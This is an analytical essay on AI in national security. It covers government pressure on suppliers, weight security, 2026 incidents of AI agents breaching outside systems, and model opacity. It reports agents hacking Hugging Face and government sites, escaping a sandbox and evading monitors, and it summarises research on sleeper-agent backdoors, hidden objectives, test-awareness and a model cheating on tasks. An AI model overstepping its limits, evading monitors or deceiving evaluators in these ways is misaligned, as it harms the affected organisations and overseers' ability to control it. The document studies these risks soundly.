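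In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. Commercial brokers sell similar data collected from smartphone apps, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. For a long time, the labor needed to read such records limited their use. If an analyst needs an hour to reconstruct one person's movements and contacts, 500 analysts would need a full year to cover a million people. A model could do the same work in days at a small fraction of the cost. Much of this surveillance might count as a "lawful use", though no legislature has debated surveillance on that scale.

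There are good reasons for Congress to close the gap rather than rely on suppliers to protect civil liberties. A company's terms cover only its own model, can change when its management does, and give the people under surveillance no rights. Agencies can also buy a similar model from another supplier, as the Pentagon has done. But while Congress decides what to do, these reasons do not justify requiring a supplier to help with a use it believes lawmakers failed to consider.

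The argument from gaps in the law is weaker for autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use, and the department has its own policy on human judgment. However, a defence secretary can change that policy because it is not a statute. Anthropic's condition would have protected against such a change, and a government might resent it for that reason.

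Both limits would also cause disputes about their meaning. A search through the phone records of 5,000 people who visited an embassy might be mass surveillance or an ordinary spy hunt. Unless the contract gives a number or a test, somebody has to decide, and Michael's complaint about calling the company in real time shows how badly that could work during a crisis. Anthropic could have agreed to let an independent official or a court interpret the limits, which would have kept them in place without giving the company a veto.

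### Powers of compulsion

The simplest way for the government to put pressure on a supplier is to buy elsewhere, which requires no special power. The Pentagon did this with its May agreements. It also used the designations to exclude a supplier, and Hegseth tried to impose a general boycott. The Commerce Department's June directive, which briefly took two Anthropic models off the market, relied on export controls and had a different stated purpose.

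None of these measures forces a company to supply anything. Hegseth threatened to do that with the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its first title lets the president make companies accept priority orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. In March 2020 Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it was already preparing to do. In 2023 President Biden used another part of the Act to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, a requirement that Trump ended in January 2025.

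The government could have ordered the existing Claude Gov without the two conditions on its use. Such an order would have been close to the Act's purpose, since the product existed and the military wanted it. But the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic would have argued that its limits on use were such terms, while the government would have argued that they were an attempt to control the customer. No court has decided whether limits on the use of software count as regular terms of sale.

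An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain requests would have been harder to defend. The regulations also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic did not supply a model without those refusals. Anthropic could also have argued that the First Amendment protects its choices about what the model will say. General Motors had not made ventilators either, but it did not contest the order it received, so that order is a weak precedent.

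Lin saw a contradiction in threatening to use the Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential, and then designating the company a danger. But a company can be both, because a government may well fear depending on a supplier it cannot do without. The remedies do contradict each other, since forcing Anthropic to supply Claude would increase that dependence, while banning Claude would end it.

Trump also wrote on 27 February that if Anthropic did not help during the six-month phase-out, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences. He named no statute. Presidents have lost in court when they tried to act without one. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled two months later that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power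 to do so.

The public record contains no order to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. If the government issued one and the courts upheld it, the department could obtain the current model and perhaps the right to use it as it liked. Compelling work on the next model would be much harder, because the engineers can resign.

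## Containment: keeping a system from being stolen, leaking or acting outside its limits

Containing a powerful model means stopping thieves from copying its weights, stopping secrets from leaking through its answers, and stopping it from doing things its operators have not allowed. Whoever holds the model, whether an army or the company that built it, has to do all three. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats stolen weights and loss of control as separate emergencies because the government would have to detect and respond to them differently.

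Suppose a navy keeps a model in a building with no connection to outside networks, and guards search everyone who leaves. A foreign spy service would find it very hard to steal the weights. But the guards wouldn't notice if a lieutenant who works there asked the model about a submarine patrol she had no need to know about and memorized the answer. They also wouldn't notice if another officer told the model to clear a backlog of spare-parts orders on the base's own network and the model did so by cancelling them.

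A limit on how fast data can leave the machines has a similar gap, because it slows the theft of the weights but does little to protect short documents. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft would take 231 days, and the machines could still send thousands of words of replies every second. A secret report of 500 words would still get out in about three hundredths of a second.

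### Five levels of protection against theft

The usual measure of how well a model is protected from theft comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that has long worked for the Pentagon. Its researchers interviewed more than thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff or seizing the building with troops. They defined five security levels (SLs), each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

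| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-step logins, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
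| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

The higher levels also need more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 protection should match what the government requires for its most sensitive compartments. Engineers could not plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault, which would make repairs harder for an army that needed the model during a battle.

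RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft by a non-profit task force that includes engineers from the AI companies, shows why. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A company cannot investigate its staff the way a government investigates applicants for a clearance, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough. Spy agencies also know about attacks that never become public. Many officials RAND interviewed said these are the great majority of the most serious attacks.

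The draft would keep the weights in sealed "enclaves", each inside a single building, and staff would have to move any large amount of data between buildings by carrying it on encrypted disks. This might rule out training one model across several sites. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of disloyal insider, but leaves measures designed for that danger to later versions of the draft.

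The experts disagreed most about the top security levels. Some told RAND that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a great power's best operation. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. State help is also risky, because an agency that guards a company's weights against foreign spies is well placed to take them itself.

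### Where the developers stand

According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were claiming that their security would keep extremists from stealing their most powerful models. They did so because they could no longer rule out that those models would help someone build a biological weapon. The claim covers theft by terrorists but not by foreign states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly security level 3 (SL3).

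That estimate may be generous. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though he expected the practice to fade. A company that allows this fails a requirement of SL2. Neither the companies' claims nor the outside estimates are based on a published inspection.

In the best-known failure of 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. This happened in April, on the day the model's restricted release began. No theft of the model's weights has been reported, and Anthropic could close that route. But RAND counted at least one earlier case, arguably two, in which a leading model's weights had permanently left its developer's control.

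Know-how is even harder to guard. A search at the gate of Los Alamos would not have found what Klaus Fuchs carried out in his head. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways in which training methods can leak, some as simple as a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and proposes a separate set of five security levels for these methods.

### What Congress has required

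The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, has three provisions on this subject. The main one, summarised in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework for AI that the department uses, weighing costs against benefits. Crowell & Moring call it an important first and note that it covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. Lawfare explains that the framework's standards will become terms in all relevant contracts.

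Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security and a report on threats by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Under section 6601, the NSA must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

The contract terms will bind only companies that sell to the department, and the NSA's guidance is voluntary. A developer that the Pentagon has excluded, such as Anthropic, therefore has less reason to meet the standard, even if its models are among those a foreign state would most like to steal. In a separate study on enforcing AI security, RAND describes alternatives, including binding standards for all high-risk developers and certification by an industry body.

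### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

Armies have long experience of containing microbes, which can escape by accident and multiply. Laboratories with the highest level of containment use several layers of protection in case one fails. Staff handle microbes inside sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply. Fans keep the air pressure in the room lower than outside, so that air leaks inwards, and fine filters clean the exhaust. Staff sterilise all waste and leave through an airlock and a chemical shower.

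These layers do little to stop a person who is allowed inside. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case.

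The worst known military accident of this kind happened in April 1979 at Compound 19, a military biological plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Anthrax spores escaped, and the wind carried them south. At least 66 people died, most of whom had lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant, and livestock died up to 50 kilometres away. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States, was not there but heard an account of the accident from colleagues. He wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and failed to record it in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without one.

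The plant did not warn the city's hospitals. Doctors first suspected pneumonia. They learned it was anthrax on about 10 April, when a pathologist, Faina Abramova, examined one of the dead. People kept falling ill for around six weeks, so a prompt warning, with antibiotics for those downwind, would probably have saved many of them. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

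The truth would have exposed a Soviet breach of the treaty banning biological weapons. When the United States raised the outbreak in 1980, Moscow repeated the story about meat, and Soviet doctors defended it in Washington in 1988. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had found the Soviet account plausible, then led a team that mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Its 1994 paper in *Science* showed that they had been in a narrow band downwind of the plant. Tissue samples that Abramova and a colleague had hidden from the KGB confirmed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

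Layers of containment are less reliable against an AI agent than against spores, which drift wherever the air takes them. An agent working towards a goal can try one route after another until it finds a gap like the missing filter. But its operators can keep a record of everything it does, which nobody had for the spores.

### Models outside their limits in 2026

During 2026, several companies' models reached real outside systems while the companies were testing or training them. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a secondary source, reports that Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations between April and July, and that a Google model entered those of three companies in May. It also reports that in July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI's agents.

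| What OpenAI's models reached | When | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| An Australian government health statistics portal | June | OpenAI told Australia on 10 September |
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI noticed odd activity on 19 July |
| US securities regulator and Census Bureau sites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed it on 25 September |
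| The open internet, from a closed research environment | September | OpenAI disclosed it within days |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered the Hugging Face break-in the most serious. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own system on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing. Russell has warned about such events for years, and he was speaking at a conference rather than publishing evidence.

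The same article cites a United Nations panel that defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, but it had failed to constrain them and had not noticed for about a week.

The government cases did less damage. OpenAI found that its agents had collected public data from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and from the Census Bureau, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* in The Insider, a Russian outlet that cites the Associated Press. In one case the agents also posted SEC data elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to break into an Education Department site. It also found misuse of sites belonging to the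 Justice and Commerce departments and five states, but could not trace all of it to OpenAI. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) reported failed attempts in Canada too.

### Who noticed, and who heard about it

Outsiders made two of these discoveries. Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, and Transluce found the attempt on the Education Department. The SEC replied that nobody had reached non-public information, and the Education Department replied that it had found no effect on its site or databases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Neither agency said in those replies that it had detected the agents itself. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials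 had warned in August that government systems might face such intrusions.

Australia waited longest to hear from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had entered the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health scheme, without permission in June. OpenAI told his government at least ten weeks later. The company found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. It may not have known about the entry in June, because it began a broad review of its agents' activity only after the Hugging Face attack. By late October, that review had led it to contact more than 100 organisations.

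Such delays are normal. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports figures from Manifold Security, which sells protection against these incidents. Across 59 public cases, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Governments have moved faster when they built a channel for urgent warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes one that American agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, it had cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

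### Who could stop the work

In every known case, the company itself decided to stop. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 25 September, hours after it disclosed the visits to government sites, it announced a wider halt covering its most capable models.

The Associated Press linked that halt to the government sites, but OpenAI later attributed it to the research model that had got onto the internet that month. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a pause it put at 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By that count the pause began around 20 September, five days before it became public.

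During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The company fixed the weaknesses they found and disconnected its training systems from the internet. It reported that no agent had found an easy way out that also evaded its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying no agent could get out.

Nobody outside the company had to approve the restart, and OpenAI did not announce it until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had separately found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes.

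Even inside the companies, it is not always clear who can order a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published safety policies in 2025, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' policies sometimes lacked clear decision authority. The American government showed in June that it could shut down access to a model within hours, but no public record shows an official ordering a company to stop training one.

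### What governments did

President Trump, who had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, ruled out a crackdown, telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". In October NIST, CISA and the NSA published voluntary advice on rogue agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the advice as ten practices, from preparation to reporting.

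In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published by the Brennan Center, a civil liberties institute, Toh (2026) wants Congress to examine the failures with a view to regulation. Two years earlier, Wasil and colleagues had suggested stronger measures, including a staffed hotline, regular emergency drills and inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear power stations. Resident inspectors would address the main weakness of 2026, that governments learned only what a company chose to tell them, when it chose to. The inspectors would need access to trade secrets and enough skill to recognise trouble that the company's own engineers had missed.

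No public report describes a model exceeding its limits on a military network. Perhaps this has never happened, or perhaps the reports are secret. A military that had such an accident would have some of the same reasons to keep quiet as the commanders of Compound 19. A House subcommittee's draft for the fiscal 2027 defence act, published by the House Armed Services Committee, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department.

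## Opacity: four ways a state can fail to understand its own system

OpenAI built the agents that broke into Hugging Face but did not foresee the break-in. A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot explain or reliably predict its behaviour. Secrecy means that someone knows a fact and keeps it from someone else, whereas opacity can remain after everyone has shared what they know. The danger in the uranium solution at Oak Ridge was a secret, because physicists at Los Alamos understood it and could explain it to the staff once the army let them.

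People can also predict what a system will do without being able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and they could predict its main effects well enough. A commander may likewise be satisfied with predictions alone if they are accurate enough for the task.

States have failed to understand their own systems in four ways. They have held machines that only foreign designers understood. They have built systems from parts they understood without foreseeing how the parts would act together. They have relied on incomplete science. And they now use AI models that learned their behaviour from examples, so nobody wrote down the rules the models follow.

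### Foreign aircraft in the Nevada desert

In August 1966 an Iraqi pilot, Munir Redfa, defected to Israel in a MiG-21, one of the Soviet Union's best fighters. Israel lent the aircraft to the United States, and between January and April 1968 American pilots flew it about 100 times from Groom Lake, the secret Nevada airfield often called Area 51. With no designer to ask, they timed how fast it accelerated, flew it against American fighters and measured how it appeared on radar. They found that it shook severely at high speed below 15,000 feet and that its engine responded slowly to the throttle. They advised other American pilots to stay low and fast and avoid slow turning fights.

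This advice did not require knowing how the aircraft was designed. Working back from behaviour to design is harder, as the MiG-25 showed. Western analysts had seen its huge wings in photographs and tracked one at about three times the speed of sound. These observations were correct, but many analysts wrongly concluded from them that it was an agile fighter. In September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, flew one to Japan, where American and Japanese engineers took it apart. Much of the airframe was heavy steel, so the aircraft needed big wings to carry its own weight, and its engines could not sustain the top speed without damage.

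The Air Force later ran a secret squadron of Soviet fighters in Nevada so its pilots could practise against them. Mechanics made spare parts, and pilots wrote their own manuals and kept to speeds and manoeuvres they had already tried. Flying them was still dangerous, and Lieutenant General Robert Bond died in a MiG-23 in April 1984. By most accounts he flew too fast and could not throttle back because of a device Soviet engineers had built into the engine, which a trained Soviet pilot would probably have known about.

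A government that downloads a foreign model with published weights is in a similar position, since the developer knows what was in the training data and the government can only test the model. But the developer understands its model much less well than the MiG's designers understood their aircraft, so even a defector from the company could not explain it fully.

### Missiles that existed only on the screen

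From inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, watched for Soviet missiles. Satellites detected the heat of launches and radars tracked objects in flight. NORAD's computers combined the reports and sent warnings to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon and a reserve command post. The system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

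On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memoranda to President Carter, staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars, which sent them some data directly, were working normally and showed no attack. The officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard.

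Engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander reported that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. Afterwards the government spent $16 million on a test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain.

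The title of the Archive's collection comes from a story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, the former CIA director. He wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. during this alarm. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m. A 3 a.m. call fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better, so Gates may have attached it to the wrong event.

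That second alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The timings below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum to Carter.

| Minutes after the first false warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen showed a small attack, and the count quickly rose to 200. No other command post saw anything |
| Under 2 | SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
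| 6 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen began to show 200, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The Pentagon ended its emergency conference, and SAC stood down a minute later |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, traced the cause to a failed chip worth 46 cents. The chip was in a machine that assembled the messages NORAD constantly sent to other posts to check its lines. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the failed chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because it received its data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending out. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Engineers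 understood each of these arrangements, and each had a sensible purpose, but nobody had worked out that together they would let the failure of one chip cause the bombers to start their engines.

Officers at the command posts disbelieved the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the reported attack differed from post to post. Technicians then installed a program to catch any repeat of the error. When the error came back on 6 June, the program missed it, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in later tests, so the accepted explanation is not quite proven.

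The lasting changes did not depend on finding every fault. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not come close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machines' error. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and it found that year that false reports were still occurring. The senators were probably right about June 1980, when relations were bad but there was no immediate crisis. But the political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that the same alarm might have had a worse outcome during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The senators also wondered whether officers busy hunting for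 a fault would have recognised a real attack.

The Soviet Union had a similar alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker that checked warnings from a new satellite system when the system reported one American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep natural light out, but near the equinox that angle could line up the sun, the clouds and the satellite. The paper calls this explanation a guess, though it fits with Moscow apparently adding a satellite with a different view the next year.

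Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says he spent most of his time improving the satellite system's software, and that the system had entered service before it was fully ready.

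The evidence does not establish the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Most of the detail comes from Petrov, and a semi-official Russian account dates a serious false alarm to July of that year. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed the warning, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

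### A bomb two and a half times too large

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

The fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the designers had counted on this. The other 60 per cent was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute very little. But fusion releases very fast neutrons, and these break up lithium-7 as well:

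⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The reaction produces helium, more tritium to burn, and a neutron that can cause further reactions. More than half the lithium, which the designers had treated as nearly inert, was therefore fuel. According to the National Security Archive, the official account of the miscalculation was still classified in 2014. The case involved both opacity, because the designers did not know about the reaction's effect before the test, and secrecy, which partly explains the gaps in the public account since then.

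The distance at which a bomb causes a given level of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so an explosion 2.5 times larger than planned extends that distance by only about 36 per cent. A generous safety margin would have covered that. Fallout did much more harm. It reached Rongelap, an atoll 110 miles away, and the authorities did not evacuate the islanders until two days after the test. They moved 236 islanders in all, along with 28 American personnel. A Japanese fishing boat was 14 miles outside the navy's declared danger area, which existed to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect health. All 23 crew members were exposed, and one died that September. According to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute later estimated that American tests might have caused up to 55 per cent of the cancers among 82 people exposed on Rongelap and a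 nearby atoll.

Officials enlarged the danger area tenfold, to 570,000 square miles. Contamination had made the firing bunker on Bikini unusable, so they controlled the remaining tests by radio from a ship. Once physicists knew what lithium-7 did, they could predict the yields of similar weapons fairly well. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that engineers based a new weapon on the Bravo device and projected a yield of 4 megatons, and that it produced 4.5 when they tested it in July 1956.

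### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Engineers can read every weight in an AI model, follow every multiplication, and say how they trained it, so there is no missing fact of this kind that somebody could supply. But a single weight rarely means anything on its own, and training never required anyone to state a rule for, say, which requests to refuse. Although the developer wrote the training procedure, it still has to find out how the model behaves, much as the pilots at Groom Lake did with the aircraft they flew.

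In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of replies that contained code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects. In about a fifth of its answers, it said alarming things, such as that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class. The researchers had not been looking for this effect, and no engineer had designed it. An army that trained its own copy of a model to write malicious code for cyber operations would be doing something rather similar.

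Developers and officials have responded with tests before release, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on the tools a model may use, and instructions to check its answers. These measures restrict or examine the model's behaviour but do not explain it.

### Which of the old remedies still work

Limits on use carry over best to AI because they don't require anyone to understand the system. A pilot could stay below the speed at which a MiG started to shake without knowing why it shook. Likewise, an officer can let a model draft supply orders but not send them. The systems around the model have to enforce the limit, however, because an instruction to the model is just another input, and nobody can predict how the model will respond to it.

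Independent sensors, such as radar and infrared satellites that rely on different physics, can also help check a model's claims about the world. If a model reports that a runway is damaged, an analyst can look at a photograph. Sensors help much less with a judgement such as whether a foreign general is bluffing. Asking a second model is easy, but it may not be an independent check, because many models have learned from much the same text. If two reviewers each miss 5 per cent of errors independently, both will miss one error in 400. If they tend to miss the same errors, both could miss as many as one in 20. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

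Human checks caught the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 because officers could consult other sensors and knew what a real attack should look like. A reviewer who sees only the model's answer has neither advantage. Reviewers also need time. People were at the controls when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003, but they had little time to decide.

Safety margins are the hardest to transfer to AI models. An engineer can build a bunker to withstand twice the expected blast because blast rises smoothly with yield. Model safety has no comparable scale, and a small change in a prompt's wording can completely change the model's answer. An army can still set margins on what surrounds the model, such as how many messages the model may send in an hour.

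More testing helps, but it reveals less about a model than it did about an aircraft. A MiG that flew steadily at 400 knots and at 450 would almost certainly do so at 425. Testers cannot fill in the gaps like that with a model, so they must rely on statistics. If a model makes no serious error in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. An army that used the model 10,000 times a day could still see up to ten serious errors daily, even if the trials resembled real use.

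Unlike the MiGs flown over Nevada, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a panel of experts, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

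### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They often train a second, simpler network to break up the model's activity into many patterns, called features, each of which responds to something people can recognise, such as Texas or a rhyme. They then strengthen or suppress a feature and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

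Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such methods on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it had often chosen possible rhymes before it began the second line. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. An official who asks a model to explain its reasoning may therefore get an account that is fluent but wrong.

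The researchers also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only part of the computation in a simplified substitute for the model. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work, and a military planning document may run to thousands of words.

The methods have done better at finding a specific fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data all succeeded, using interpretability alongside other techniques. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This is a reason for a state to seek more than ordinary access. A sealed copy of the weights would let its own researchers examine the model's internals,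 but without the training data they would have less to work with than the successful teams.

After *Emergent Misalignment* appeared, OpenAI researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that they associated with a "toxic persona", and could make the bad behaviour stronger or weaker by adjusting it. In April 2026 Anthropic researchers reported patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions, and found that strengthening the one for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw its behaviour change. They don't show that the model feels anything, or that the feature is the only cause of the behaviour.

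In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that one popular method of finding features did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and gave work on that method lower priority. Another approach is to build models that are easier to read. OpenAI researchers did this in November 2025 by forcing most of a model's weights to zero, which left small circuits they could trace. But those models were far less capable than ordinary ones for the same computing power. The approach might suit a small system with one narrow military job, but it would not produce a readable frontier model.

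Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in April 2025 that his company wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Published results fall well short of that. Researchers can use interpretability to confirm a suspicion, and sometimes to uncover a fault that testers missed, but they cannot certify that a model has no hidden fault because they can examine only the features they have found and the prompts they have tried. A defence ministry could reasonably reject a model because of what an interpretability team discovered in it, but a search that found nothing would not be reasonable grounds for approval.

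### People are opaque too

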